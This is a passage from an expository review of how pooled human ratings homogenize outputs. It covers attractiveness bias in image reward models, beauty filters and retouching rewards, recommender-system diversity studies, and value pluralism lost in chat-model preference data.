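Rating instructions can also introduce a preference for beauty. Xu and colleagues' guide describes an image that deserves the top fidelity score as free of errors and "beautiful and coordinated". Ma and colleagues gave HPSv3's raters structured criteria to minimize subjective bias, but one criterion was visual appeal. Careful instructions may do little to reduce other biases, as ImageReward's effect on race and gender suggests.

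### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct finished reward models. Their correction starts from the original score S and the predicted attractiveness A, and computes a new score:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimize

(S − Ŝ)² + λ × I(A; Ŝ)

with the first term taken over all the images used for fitting. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness tells you about its new score. It is zero when the two are independent. The first term keeps the new score close to the old one, and λ sets the balance between the two aims.

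They fitted the correction on 1,000 faces from each of five generators and tested it on 9,000 more from each. The table gives the correlation between score and predicted attractiveness before and after the correction.

| Reward model | FLUX.2 | LongCat | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
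| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 → −0.01 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| HPSv3 | 0.09 → −0.01 | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| MPS | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.31 → 0.00 |

The adjustment is small. To reduce the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 0.33 to 0.09, β₀ has to lower the score by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation increase in attractiveness.

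However, the formula doesn't include the prompt. The researchers want attractiveness to count only when the prompt asks for it, but this correction would subtract just as much when the prompt asks for an attractive face. It also wouldn't specifically reward an unattractive face for matching its prompt. The results cover only scores, so it isn't yet known whether a generator optimized on the corrected reward would stop making everyone attractive. The corrected reward would probably also be worse at predicting which faces raters choose, because raters favour attractive ones.

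### How much of this comes from pooling

Suppose every rater picks the more attractive of two equally well-made portraits 60% of the time. The pooled ratings then show the same 60% preference, and the Bradley–Terry model learns a reward gap of about 0.4. A separate reward model for each rater would learn the same gap, so in this case pooling doesn't create the bias and personalization wouldn't remove it.

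As with the earlier 73–27 split, the same total could instead come from people with opposite tastes, if 60 always chose the attractive face and 40 never did. Personalization would then help the 40. The evidence favours the first explanation, though not conclusively. Mannering and colleagues averaged the results within each participant before testing them, so a few people who made many lopsided choices couldn't produce the result on their own. The bias also appears in several reward models trained on different groups of raters. But 47 people ranking celebrity portraits is a small and narrow sample, and we can't tell from the p-values how many of them went against the trend.

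Pooling may still standardize what counts as attractive. In the rating study, people favoured faces they themselves found attractive, and these may differ from person to person. A pooled reward model keeps what the raters' tastes have in common and averages out much of the rest, so someone with unusual taste would get faces that fit the common taste. A personalized reward could correct that, but by learning which faces that person finds attractive, it might also strengthen the link between attractiveness and reward. It would then serve them even worse when they need a plain face for a particular picture.

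The automatic measure of attractiveness can't show how large this effect is, because it also learned from pooled labels. Mannering and colleagues trained it on CelebA's yes-or-no labels and on Liang and colleagues' beauty scores, which are averages over 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27. Those volunteers agreed fairly well but not completely, and their scores for a face typically had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 on the five-point scale. A face with a predicted attractiveness of 0.87 fits these pooled labels, but the person who asked for it may not find it attractive.

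## Beauty filters: one standard applied to many faces

A beauty filter changes a picture of a real person, usually the user. Software finds the face, locates features such as the eyes and lips, and redraws them, often in live video. *OpenFilter* (Riccio, Psomas and colleagues, 2022) describes the features that popular filters share: smooth, evenly coloured skin, almond-shaped eyes, full lips, a small nose and prominent cheekbones. Some filters also reshape the chin or lighten the skin.

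On Instagram, the person who makes a filter chooses the look it should produce. The eight filters that Riccio and colleagues studied came from six users who describe themselves as filter or digital artists. Other retouching software learns from pairs of original and retouched photographs to reproduce the retouched version pixel by pixel, so it picks up the retoucher's style. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took a newer approach in *BeautyGRPO*, using a reward model to train a retouching tool.

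### A reward for retouching

Yang and colleagues, several of whom work for the phone maker vivo, began with 10,000 comparisons between two retouched versions of the same portrait. Three large AI models scored each pair on skin smoothing, blemish removal, texture, clarity and preservation of identity. Trained annotators then checked the scores, and senior experts settled disagreements between the annotators and the models. Unlike HPSv3's developers, who dropped many contested pairs, Yang and colleagues kept theirs but gave each a single answer, so the reward model still couldn't learn that opinions had differed.

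The reward model receives the original portrait and the retouched ones, and assesses the five qualities in writing before it picks a winner. It has no information about what the person in the portrait wanted changed. The annotation treats acne as a flaw and moles as part of someone's identity. This is a sensible default, but it is wrong for a person who wants a mole removed.

During training, the retouching tool makes eight versions of each portrait, and the training method compares their rewards:

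advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tool more likely to produce versions with a positive advantage. Because of the division, eight versions with nearly equal rewards can change the tool about as much as eight with very different rewards, so a slight preference in the reward model can have a large effect on the results.

The eight versions differ because the method adds random noise, which can leave visible specks on a face. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues steer each version towards a highly rated retouch of the same portrait:

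next image = (1 − λ) × (the tool's own step + noise) + λ × (a step straight towards the rated retouch)

The weight λ starts near 1 and falls to 0, so the rated retouch sets the overall structure and the tool then explores the details. The retouch steers the tool only during training.

The table compares the result with other tools. The identity score comes from ArcFace, a face-recognition model, and is higher when the retouched face is closer to the original. NIMA predicts how people would rate a photograph's looks. The last column shows which of five retouched versions 100 people chose as their favourite.

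| Tool | Identity | NIMA | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetouchFormer | 0.986 | 4.72 | 8.5% |
| VRetouchEr | 0.978 | 4.59 | 6.5% |
| FLUX Kontext, trained on examples | 0.973 | 4.69 | 12% |
| The same, then trained with BeautyGRPO | 0.952 | 5.12 | 63.25% |
| Nano Banana | 0.889 | 4.92 | 9.75% |

People clearly liked the reward-trained version, which won at least half the choices in every age and gender group. That is strong evidence of broad appeal, but like PickScore's win rate, it can't show whether a minority consistently disagreed. The NIMA scores add less evidence because the version used here was trained on AVA's photo-contest votes, which are also pooled ratings.

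The reward training preserved identity fairly well, though the identity score fell from 0.973 to 0.952, where 1 is perfect. Yang and colleagues accept this drop in exchange for better aesthetics. Without the steering, the same kind of training lowered the score to 0.882.

Skin texture is harder to judge. Pores and moles survive in their examples, whereas Nano Banana sometimes mistakes moles for defects. Their automatic quality scores also rose, but those scores measure whether skin looks real, so convincing invented pores would score as well as the person's own. Counting how many moles, scars and freckles survived would be a better test.

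### More alike, but still recognizable

Riccio and colleagues tested whether ordinary Instagram filters make people look more alike. They applied each of the eight filters to an equal share of FairFace, a deliberately diverse collection of 108,501 face photographs. They then used six face-recognition models to turn faces into embeddings, and measured the difference between two faces as the straight-line distance between their embeddings. For each model, they measured 500 pairs of faces before and after filtering.

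The average distance shrank in all six tests. The paper doesn't report what percentage of pairs moved closer, but its t-statistics allow a rough estimate. Dividing them by √500 gives average reductions of 0.4 to 1.4 times the standard deviation of the changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 65% of pairs moved closer on one model's measure and 91% on another's. Homogenization was common, but its size depended heavily on how the researchers measured it.

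A filter doesn't homogenize faces merely by changing all of them. If it moved every embedding by the same amount in the same direction, the distances would stay the same. It has to pull faces towards a shared target. In the simplest case, it moves each face a fraction a of the way to a target t:

filtered face = (1 − a) × original face + a × t

The distance between any two faces then shrinks by the fraction a. At a = 0.2, every pair of faces is 20% closer, but the faces that differed most still do. A slider for the filter's strength would let the user change a but not t.

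Part of the measured effect may come from lost detail rather than from filters pushing faces toward a shared ideal. Riccio and colleagues also blurred and pixelated the original photographs, and in some tests this increased the similarity between faces about as much as the filters did. Filters smooth the skin, so some of the lost detail is real homogenization, but the test can't separate it from changes to face shape.

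To see whether people stayed recognizable, the researchers filtered more than 13,000 photographs of public figures and tested how accurately three recognition models could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Accuracy was 99.8% on the originals and 99.4% to 99.6% when different photographs of the same person had different filters. The worst single filter, which also changed the contrast and colour of the whole picture, lowered accuracy to about 96%.

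So a filter can make faces more alike without hiding who they belong to. But passing this test is weak evidence that a filter preserves identity, because a recognition model can match a filtered photo to a person who thinks it looks nothing like them.

### Whose features does the target have?

Riccio and Oliver (2022), in *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse*, used the same filtered photographs to test whether the shared target looks white. They took 5,000 faces from each of seven groups and ran two programs on them that predict a person's race. The table gives the average score out of 100 for the label "white", before and after filtering.

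| Group in the dataset | DeepFace | FairFace's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.4 → 7.2 | 2.6 → 6.0 |
| East Asian | 10.8 → 14.0 | 30.9 → 32.1 |
| Indian | 10.1 → 15.1 | 42.0 → 45.0 |
| Latino | 20.7 → 26.9 | 27.9 → 29.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 27.7 → 35.4 | 28.6 → 32.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 8.9 → 12.5 | 27.0 → 27.7 |
| White | 53.5 → 57.9 | 76.4 → 81.4 |

Every number rises, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the increases are modest, and under one point for Southeast Asian faces on the second classifier. That classifier was also biased towards "white" on unfiltered photographs, and the bias may grow whenever a face becomes harder to classify. Riccio and Oliver call their results preliminary and say they still need to separate the filters' bias from the classifiers'. The photographs' low resolution probably weakened the filters, which would make the increases smaller.

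A second problem is that Bold Glamour, a realistic TikTok filter, guesses whether the user is male or female and alters the face accordingly, with no way to correct the guess, as the position paper *Filters of Identity* (2025) reports. Errors are more common for some racial groups, especially Black women. The filter also tends to produce lighter skin, smaller noses, larger eyes and fuller lips. The paper calls this a western standard, though that description fits the lighter skin better than the fuller lips. *What TikTok Claims, what Bold Glamour Does* (Doh, Canali and Oliver, 2025) contrasts the filter's effects with TikTok's stated commitment to inclusivity.

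Guessing someone's gender is a crude form of personalization. It replaces one standard with two, and a user the software misclassifies gets the one meant for someone else. Even a correct guess is weak evidence of how that particular man or woman wants to look.

### How strangers judge filtered faces

Most raters find filtered faces more attractive. *What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) applied a filter from a popular selfie app to photographs of 462 people of various ages and ethnicities. Each of the 2,748 raters scored ten faces from 1 to 7 on several traits. Half of those faces were filtered, but the raters didn't know this and never saw the same person twice.

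The median attractiveness rating rose for 96.1% of the faces and stayed the same for the rest. The average rating went from 3.57 to 5.01, and the variance between faces fell from 0.83 to 0.60. Faces with low initial ratings gained most. This would happen if the filter pulled every face towards one standard, but noisy ratings and a scale that stops at 7 would also produce some of this pattern.

The 96.1% is a share of faces, not of raters. Each score is the median of about 30 people's ratings, and a median can rise even if several people would have preferred the original. Because nobody saw both versions of a face, the study can't show how many such people there were. The raters were mostly white, and most lived in Britain or the United States.

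Filtered faces also got higher ratings for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness, as the halo effect predicts. But attractiveness predicted some of these ratings less well among the filtered faces. The table shows how much a trait's rating rose with each extra point of attractiveness, and the share of the variation between faces that attractiveness accounted for.

| Trait | Extra points, original | Extra points, filtered | Variation, original | Variation, filtered |
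|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.12 | 33% | 4% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18% | 7% |
| Sociability | 0.39 | 0.38 | 36% | 32% |
| Happiness | 0.39 | 0.35 | 26% | 19% |

*Lookism* (2024), a paper on appearance bias in computer vision, uses such results to suggest that filters could "level the playing field" for people whom others judge unattractive. The argument works best if everyone uses a filter. If only some people do, they gain an advantage and the others have a new reason to use one too. The argument also treats conformity as the remedy for a bias against people who don't conform. Conforming may help someone looking for a job, but they may still dislike having to do it.

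The benefits weren't equal either. Among filtered faces, both men and women rated the men as more intelligent than the women. Gulati and colleagues also conclude that men found women less intelligent after filtering than before. That claim is less well supported because it compares ratings on two scales that the researchers fitted separately and describe as unsuitable for such comparisons.

### How users feel about their own faces

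Strangers' approval doesn't show that users are satisfied. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026) reviews research on how people react to digitally altered versions of themselves. Only eight studies met its criteria, and they covered avatars and virtual make-up as well as filters.

There are few experiments, and the only one classified as a randomized trial used a slimming filter, not a typical face filter. People who saw themselves through it compared themselves with others more than people who saw someone else through a filter. This suggests that an idealized version of oneself is an unusually powerful point of comparison, but it doesn't show how people would have felt without a filter. In three experiments from another paper, virtual mirrors and make-up affected the gap between people's actual and ideal looks differently depending on how they already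 felt about their appearance. For some users, the technology could narrow the gap and indirectly make them kinder to themselves.

Surveys cover more people but can't establish causes. Among 536 users of face filters, those who used them to look ideal tended to accept themselves less, while those who used them to look like themselves, or to become something else entirely, tended to accept themselves more. Another study linked appearance-enhancing filters with dissatisfaction but found no such link for silly ones. People's reasons for using a filter seem to matter at least as much as whether they use one. This fits the idea of contextual preference, since the same person may add dog ears for one purpose and shrink their nose for another.

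Unhappiness may also lead people to use filters. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, surveyed 339 young Chinese women twice, six months apart. Anxiety about appearance in the first survey correlated at 0.49 with filter use in the second, and early filter use correlated at 0.57 with later anxiety. Both links remained after the researchers controlled for starting levels, age, education and body mass index. They did not control for a general tendency to worry or for total time on social media, either of which could cause both anxiety about appearance and filter use.

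This evidence doesn't show that most users object to filters. Gulati and colleagues cite a survey in which 90% of women aged 18 to 30 reported using one before posting selfies, and Soman and colleagues describe people who enjoyed filters as a creative tool. None of the eight studies that Soman and colleagues reviewed directly measured positive body image, so the research was more likely to find harm than benefit. Still, a person can freely choose a filter and like the picture but feel worse when they look in the mirror.

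Automatic beauty filters raise a separate issue of consent. In *Beauty Filters*, Opitz (2020) mentions the blogger Melissa Wells, who criticized Samsung for building one into its phone cameras. One complaint doesn't show how many people mind, but a default filter can understandably bother even someone who likes filters they choose themselves. Ma, Yu and colleagues note that the Chinese video app Douyin offers its filters at the point of recording, where using one takes almost no effort.

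### How far the comparison with reward models goes

The Instagram filters show that homogenization doesn't require pooled ratings. Six creators made eight filters with broadly similar results, without a reward model guiding them. The creators may share a taste, or users may reward that look with their attention, in which case popularity acts partly as a vote. Riccio and colleagues chose these filters because they were popular, so less popular ones could be more varied. Replacing a pooled reward with a human designer wouldn't by itself give each user a personal standard.

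Filters also leave users more control than a fine-tuned image generator usually does. Someone who dislikes a filter can switch it off and see the unfiltered face, or try another filter, but users of a generator that has stopped making a certain kind of face have no original to return to. An optional filter is therefore a mild case of one standard overriding individual preference. A default filter is a more serious case, particularly if the phone doesn't save the unaltered picture.

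BeautyGRPO is much closer to the image reward models, because a shared reward shaped the tool before anyone used it. The annotators and the 100 people in the preference study judged portraits of other people, which matters more here than it would for pictures of lighthouses. To them a scar is just a mark on the skin, but the person in the portrait may see it as a flaw, a memory or simply part of how they look. A developer could learn how people see their own faces by asking them to compare the original and retouched versions of their own photographs, and to pick both the version they like best and the one that looks most like them.

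## Recommender systems: personal suggestions and growing similarity

A recommender system suggests songs, films or products, and it usually ranks the catalogue separately for each user. It has a record of what that person chose before, while most reward models have no information about who is asking. Personal recommendations tend to make people less alike than a single list of hits does, but they can still make people more alike than no recommendations would. This suggests that pooling is not the only cause of homogenization.

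### Two kinds of diversity

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) distinguishes "intra-user" diversity, which is how varied one person's choices are, from "inter-user" diversity, which is how much people's choices differ from one another's. A filter bubble is a loss of intra-user diversity, and homogenization is a loss of inter-user diversity.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a catalogue of four songs, A to D. The overlap in the table is the Jaccard index, which is the number of songs both play divided by the number at least one plays.

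| | Ana plays | Ben plays | Songs per person | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | A, B | B, C | 2 | 0.33 |
| Both get the same hits | A, B, C | A, B, C | 3 | 1 |
| Each gets a narrow niche | A | D | 1 | 0 |

With the hits, Ana and Ben each hear more songs than before, but they now hear the same ones. With the niches, each hears fewer songs, and they have none in common. Ana could truthfully report that the hits had broadened her listening, but she can't see that Ben is playing the same songs. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, an early theoretical paper, similarly argues that recommenders can push each shopper to new products while pushing everyone to the same ones.

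Many studies instead measure how evenly total consumption is spread over the catalogue. They usually use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item sells equally well and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all sales. This can miss homogenization entirely. The Gini coefficient is 0 both when Ana and Ben each play all four songs and when Ana plays only A and B while Ben plays only C and D, but their overlap is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

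### Training on choices the system shaped

Recommenders are usually retrained on what people did while an earlier version was guiding them. A song at the top of the list gets extra plays because of its position, and the next version counts those plays as evidence of taste. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated this feedback loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). Simulation helps because the researchers set everyone's true preferences and therefore know them.

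Each simulated community had 100 users. Ten new items arrived in every round, and each user picked one item they hadn't had before. Users knew most of what an item was worth to them (98% on average), but they also favoured items near the top of the list:

chosen item = the one with the highest known worth × rank^(−0.8)

An item in tenth place therefore had to be worth 6.3 times as much as the item in first place to beat it. This strongly favors items near the top, although Chaney and colleagues report that their results held for other versions of the formula.

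They tested four common methods. A popularity recommender gives everyone the same list, with the most consumed items first. Content filtering matches an item's labels to the user's profile, and social filtering relies on the choices of the user's contacts. Matrix factorization describes each user u and each item i with a short list of numbers, learned from everyone's choices, and combines them into a score:

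score = θ_u1 × β_i1 + θ_u2 × β_i2 + …

Users who have made similar choices get similar values of θ, so each user's choices influence what the others see. A random list and an ideal list, which ranked items by their true worth to each user, served as comparisons.

Some similarity is desirable, since two jazz fans should share some records. The researchers therefore paired each user with the user the recommender represented most similarly, measured how much their choices overlapped, and subtracted the pair's overlap under the ideal list. If two users would share 20% of their items under the ideal list but 30% under matrix factorization, the excess is 10 percentage points.

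When the researchers trained each recommender only once, after 50 rounds, overlap rose a little above the ideal and then fell back. When they retrained it every round, every method except the random list pushed overlap above the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in the items' value to users. Personalization reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Among randomly chosen pairs of users, the popularity list increased similarity most, followed by matrix factorization and social filtering, and content filtering increased it least.

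With every method, the users who did worst compared with the ideal list tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes may suffer most, because a short list of numbers may describe their preferences badly. That is plausible, but a correlation across users doesn't prove it. In a preliminary test, weighting choices to correct for the recommender's influence increased users' benefit and reduced similarity.

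*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found evidence of such a loop on one of China's largest short-video apps. For about a week in 2022, the platform ranked clips higher if they showed celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. The boost applied to a random tenth of users between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and higher overall use persisted for weeks after the campaign.

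Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn whether they liked it. These users' reactions to the clip supplied the missing data, and their feeds then shifted towards related videos. The effect is surprisingly large for one short clip. Users can't react to items they never see, so a wrong estimate of their taste can last until something outside the feedback loop changes it.

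### Field studies that seem to disagree

Results from real platforms are less uniform than those from the simulation. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017; journal version 2019) analysed a two-week experiment on a large retailer's Canadian website, covering 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. About a tenth of visitors saw "people who purchased this item also purchased" suggestions, another tenth saw a version based on views, and the control group saw none.

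Both kinds of suggestion concentrated purchases. With the purchase-based version, the best-selling subcategory's share of sales rose from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the top five's share from 10.0% to 14.5%. Shoppers also bought across more combinations of subcategories, but similar shoppers explored the same ones. The effect on the variety of each person's purchases was unclear, partly because most buyers bought only one item.

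*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the opposite on Spotify. The experiment included 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic information. The control group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country.

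Personal suggestions increased podcast plays by 28.90%, though from a low base of about 0.08 per user. The gain came from more people trying podcasts, since those who would have tried one anyway played slightly fewer. Listeners' mixes of categories also differed more from the average mix, and the researchers' measure of this difference rose by 5.96%. This was partly because each listener's own mix narrowed. Someone who plays only comedy is further from the average than someone who plays a bit of everything. But plays were also spread more evenly over individual podcasts, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.692 to 0.642.

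It is harder to measure how much each person's listening narrowed. Among people who played at least one podcast, variety was 11.51% lower with personal suggestions. But the suggestions also changed who listened, so this comparison doesn't isolate their effect on variety. If non-listeners count as having zero variety, average variety across all users was 21.16% higher with suggestions. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with or without the suggestions, and again found less variety. All these effects shrank quickly or disappeared once the experiment ended.

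Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and Lee and Hosanagar's to differences in algorithms, settings and measures. Differences in measures can't explain all of it, because the same measure, the Gini coefficient, rose in the retail experiment and fell in the podcast one. The control groups probably explain much of the conflict. Lee and Hosanagar compared suggestions with no suggestions, whereas Holtz and colleagues compared personal suggestions with popular ones. A personal list can make people less alike than a list of hits would, while still drawing them towards fewer products than they would find by themselves. The podcast suggestions also stayed fixed during the experiment, so no feedback loop could develop, while the retailer retrained its recommender every three days.

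The podcast experiment is the closer parallel to replacing a pooled reward with a personal one, because its control group received recommendations based on the pooled tastes of a demographic group. Its result is encouraging for that change.

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied variety within each person's listening but not similarity between people. They analyzed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They represented songs as points, placing songs that often share a playlist close together, and measured how tightly each person's plays clustered, so two Beatles songs count as less diverse than a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

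For the vast majority of users, the music that Spotify selected was less varied than the music they chose themselves. People whose listening became more varied over a year also tended to move away from Spotify's selections. People may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same, so neither result shows that recommendations narrow taste. In these results, "algorithmic" listening also included charts and playlists made by editors. *Follow the guides* (2021), another study of music streaming, separated algorithmic from editorial recommendations and found that they can have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of listener.

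Anderson and colleagues also ran a one-week experiment with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, who listened to playlists devoted to particular decades. Ranking the songs by closeness to the user's taste, instead of by popularity, increased plays by 25.66% for specialists, whose listening is tightly clustered, and by 10.03% for generalists. Skips also rose, by 2.89% for specialists and 4.71% for generalists. Users' tastes evidently differed, and ranking by popularity reduced plays more for specialists than for generalists.

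### What newer studies add

Two papers on Netflix support the view that better personalization spreads consumption across more titles. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), most of whose authors worked for Netflix, fitted a model to viewing data and estimated that going back to matrix factorization would cut engagement by 4%, that going back to a popularity ranking would cut it by 12%, and that consumption would become less diverse. Moderately popular titles gained most from the current system. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment in which improving the recommender raised engagement. It attributes this to the improved version replacing superstar titles that suited a viewer poorly with less popular ones that suited them better.

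Both papers compare one recommender with another, as Holtz and colleagues did, so they don't contradict Lee and Hosanagar, who compared recommendations with no recommendations. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) comes closer to challenging their result. People who adopted Spotify played a wider range of music, which makes chance overlaps between listeners more likely. After adjusting for that, adoption made listeners less alike, and the effect grew over time. But adopting Spotify also gives people a huge catalogue, so its recommendations may not be the cause.

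Recent simulations suggest that the results depend heavily on the algorithm and the catalogue. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real Amazon purchases and listening on the music site Last.fm, then simulated two years of choices with eight recommenders, retrained monthly. Each simulated user followed a suggestion with a fixed probability and otherwise chose independently.

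On the Amazon data, moving from never following suggestions to always following them more than doubled the average overlap between users for three of the eight recommenders. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%, and one recommender slightly reduced overlap. The Last.fm data had 9,254 artists for 366 users, compared with 1,448 items for 1,021 users on Amazon, so listeners could differ much more in what they chose.

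Barlacchi and colleagues also found that a comparison at a single moment can mislead. At the end of the two years, users who relied more on suggestions often had more varied consumption. But each person's consumption had become less varied over that time at every level of reliance, including zero, so recommendations can't be the only cause. The rule for independent choices may cause some of the narrowing, because it draws 40% of the options from what the user has consumed most and 40% from what is popular overall. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) had already modeled how people narrow their consumption without any recommender. In their model, recommendations counteract the narrowing but make users more alike.

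An accurate recommender may avoid much of this growing similarity. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), nearly all the recommenders increased individual exploration but reduced collective diversity, by as much as 28%. With the one exception, which was also the most accurate, collective diversity was about the same when users followed all its suggestions as when they followed none.

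### What carries over to reward models

An ordinary reward model treats all users as the same, like the popularity recommender in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. The podcast experiment suggests that personalized image rewards could make outputs less alike across people. The simulation suggests, however, that similarity can return if developers keep retraining on choices that earlier versions shaped.

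Reward models can form such a loop. An older aesthetic predictor selected photographs for HPSv3's training data. People can also vote only on images that exist. If fine-tuned generators stop making glossy pictures, later votes will include few of them, and the next reward model will have little data on how much people like them. The loop is slower than a recommender's because developers often reuse one set of ratings for years. In the simulation, a single round of training did little lasting harm, but new items kept arriving whatever the recommender did. A dataset of generated images has no such outside supply unless developers add photographs, artworks or images from other generators.

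Popularity affects reward models less directly than it affects recommender systems. A popularity recommender counts plays, so exposure alone can raise an item's score. The Bradley–Terry model uses the share of comparisons that an output wins, so 73 wins out of 100 give the same score as 7,300 out of 10,000. Extra exposure makes the score more precise without raising it. A rare style is at a disadvantage because its score is based on little evidence, or on guesses from more common styles.

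Both kinds of system also use quick reactions to stand in for what people want on reflection. Anderson and colleagues treated plays as a sign of satisfaction and skips as a sign of dissatisfaction. The Chinese video app ranks videos by predicted actions such as viewing time, likes and shares, weighted according to its business goals. The bedtime campaign was meant to get people to sleep. It improved their feeds by the app's standard, but some of those still watching at 3 a.m. may not have wanted to be.

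Short-term reactions may also differ from long-term satisfaction. Among Spotify's least active paying users, specialists left the service at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, while generalists left at a rate 5 points above it. Variety may not be the cause, since keen music fans may both explore more and stay longer. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) concludes that diversity works best as an option that users control. In the 53-day trial it describes, the click rate was 65.37% for standard recommendations and 62.07% for a version designed to be more diverse, and participants changed their settings 248 times.

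Choosing between two images is more deliberate than letting a video play, so votes may be better evidence of preference than clicks. But someone who likes a vivid picture at first sight may tire of the style after seeing a hundred like it, and a single comparison can't record that.

The biggest difference is that a recommender selects from a catalogue, while fine-tuning on a reward changes what the generator makes. If a recommender never suggests song D, Ben can still search for it. In Lee and Hosanagar's experiment, niche products sold more with recommendations, although their share of total sales fell. In the earlier example with 60% grain fans, strong fine-tuning cut glossy pictures to 0.4% of the generator's output, and a gloss fan has no catalogue to search for the missing ones. Picking the best of several samples is closer to recommending because it leaves the generator unchanged.

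Recommenders can also eventually affect what gets made. Chaney and colleagues note that Amazon and Netflix produce content based on data about what their customers consume. But when a studio stops making one kind of film, the old ones stay in the catalogue and other studios can still make more, whereas when a fine-tuned generator stops producing a style, all its users lose it at once.

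## Chat models: disagreement that raters never get to express

In most of the cases so far, people's votes recorded a disagreement and a later step discarded it. With chat models, the disagreement can be lost before anyone votes. Raters usually choose among answers that a language model wrote. If those answers all take the same stance, a rater who prefers a different stance cannot show it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta, measured how often this happens and built a dataset, Community Alignment, to reduce the problem.

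### People and models on the same scales

The researchers compared people's preferences with models' answers on two scales that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance.

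The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four short answers to each. Three answers differed in values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two scales above. A secular-rational or self-expression answer counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. A person's position on a scale was the average score of their choices.

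Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts, 20 times each. GPT-4o classified which side of the balanced answer each response fell on, and its labels matched the researchers' 80–91% of the time.

People's positions spread widely around the middle in every country. In English, nearly all the models were in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. The researchers found that 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales. This measure is rough because it counts people as matched even if they score far above every model.

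The comparison also exaggerates how much more people vary than models. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, which was 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. An American would have seen about 14 prompts on the two scales. If these were evenly divided, fewer than 3 of the 7 choices on each scale would count. An average of three choices varies a lot by chance, whereas each model's score covers all the prompts. But chance doesn't explain why the models all lean the same way. When the researchers restored the default choices, people's positions shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

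People also chose the default answer more often than the 25% expected from random choice, so many were evidently happy with what an ordinary chatbot would have told them. The other choices show real demand for something else, though some people may have been reacting to style instead of values.

Most of the variation was within countries, and countries differed little from one another on the two scales for these everyday prompts. A separate model for each country would therefore still miss most of the disagreement.

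### What a rater cannot choose

Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want comfort that draws on their faith, and others want a secular answer. If a model writes a secular answer 96% of the time, four independently drawn answers will all be secular 85% of the time. When that happens, a religious rater who picks the warmest answer casts the same vote as an atheist who likes warmth.

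The Bradley–Terry penalty depends only on score differences between answers that someone compared. If no comparison includes a spiritual answer, its score could be −10 or 10 without changing the penalty. A neural reward model will still score such an answer, but only by extrapolating from other answers. Hiring more raters or recording who they are doesn't help. Pooling, which ranks answers by their Borda counts, can only combine votes that people were able to cast. The preference can't be recovered from raters' choices alone, but a rater could still explain in words what was missing.

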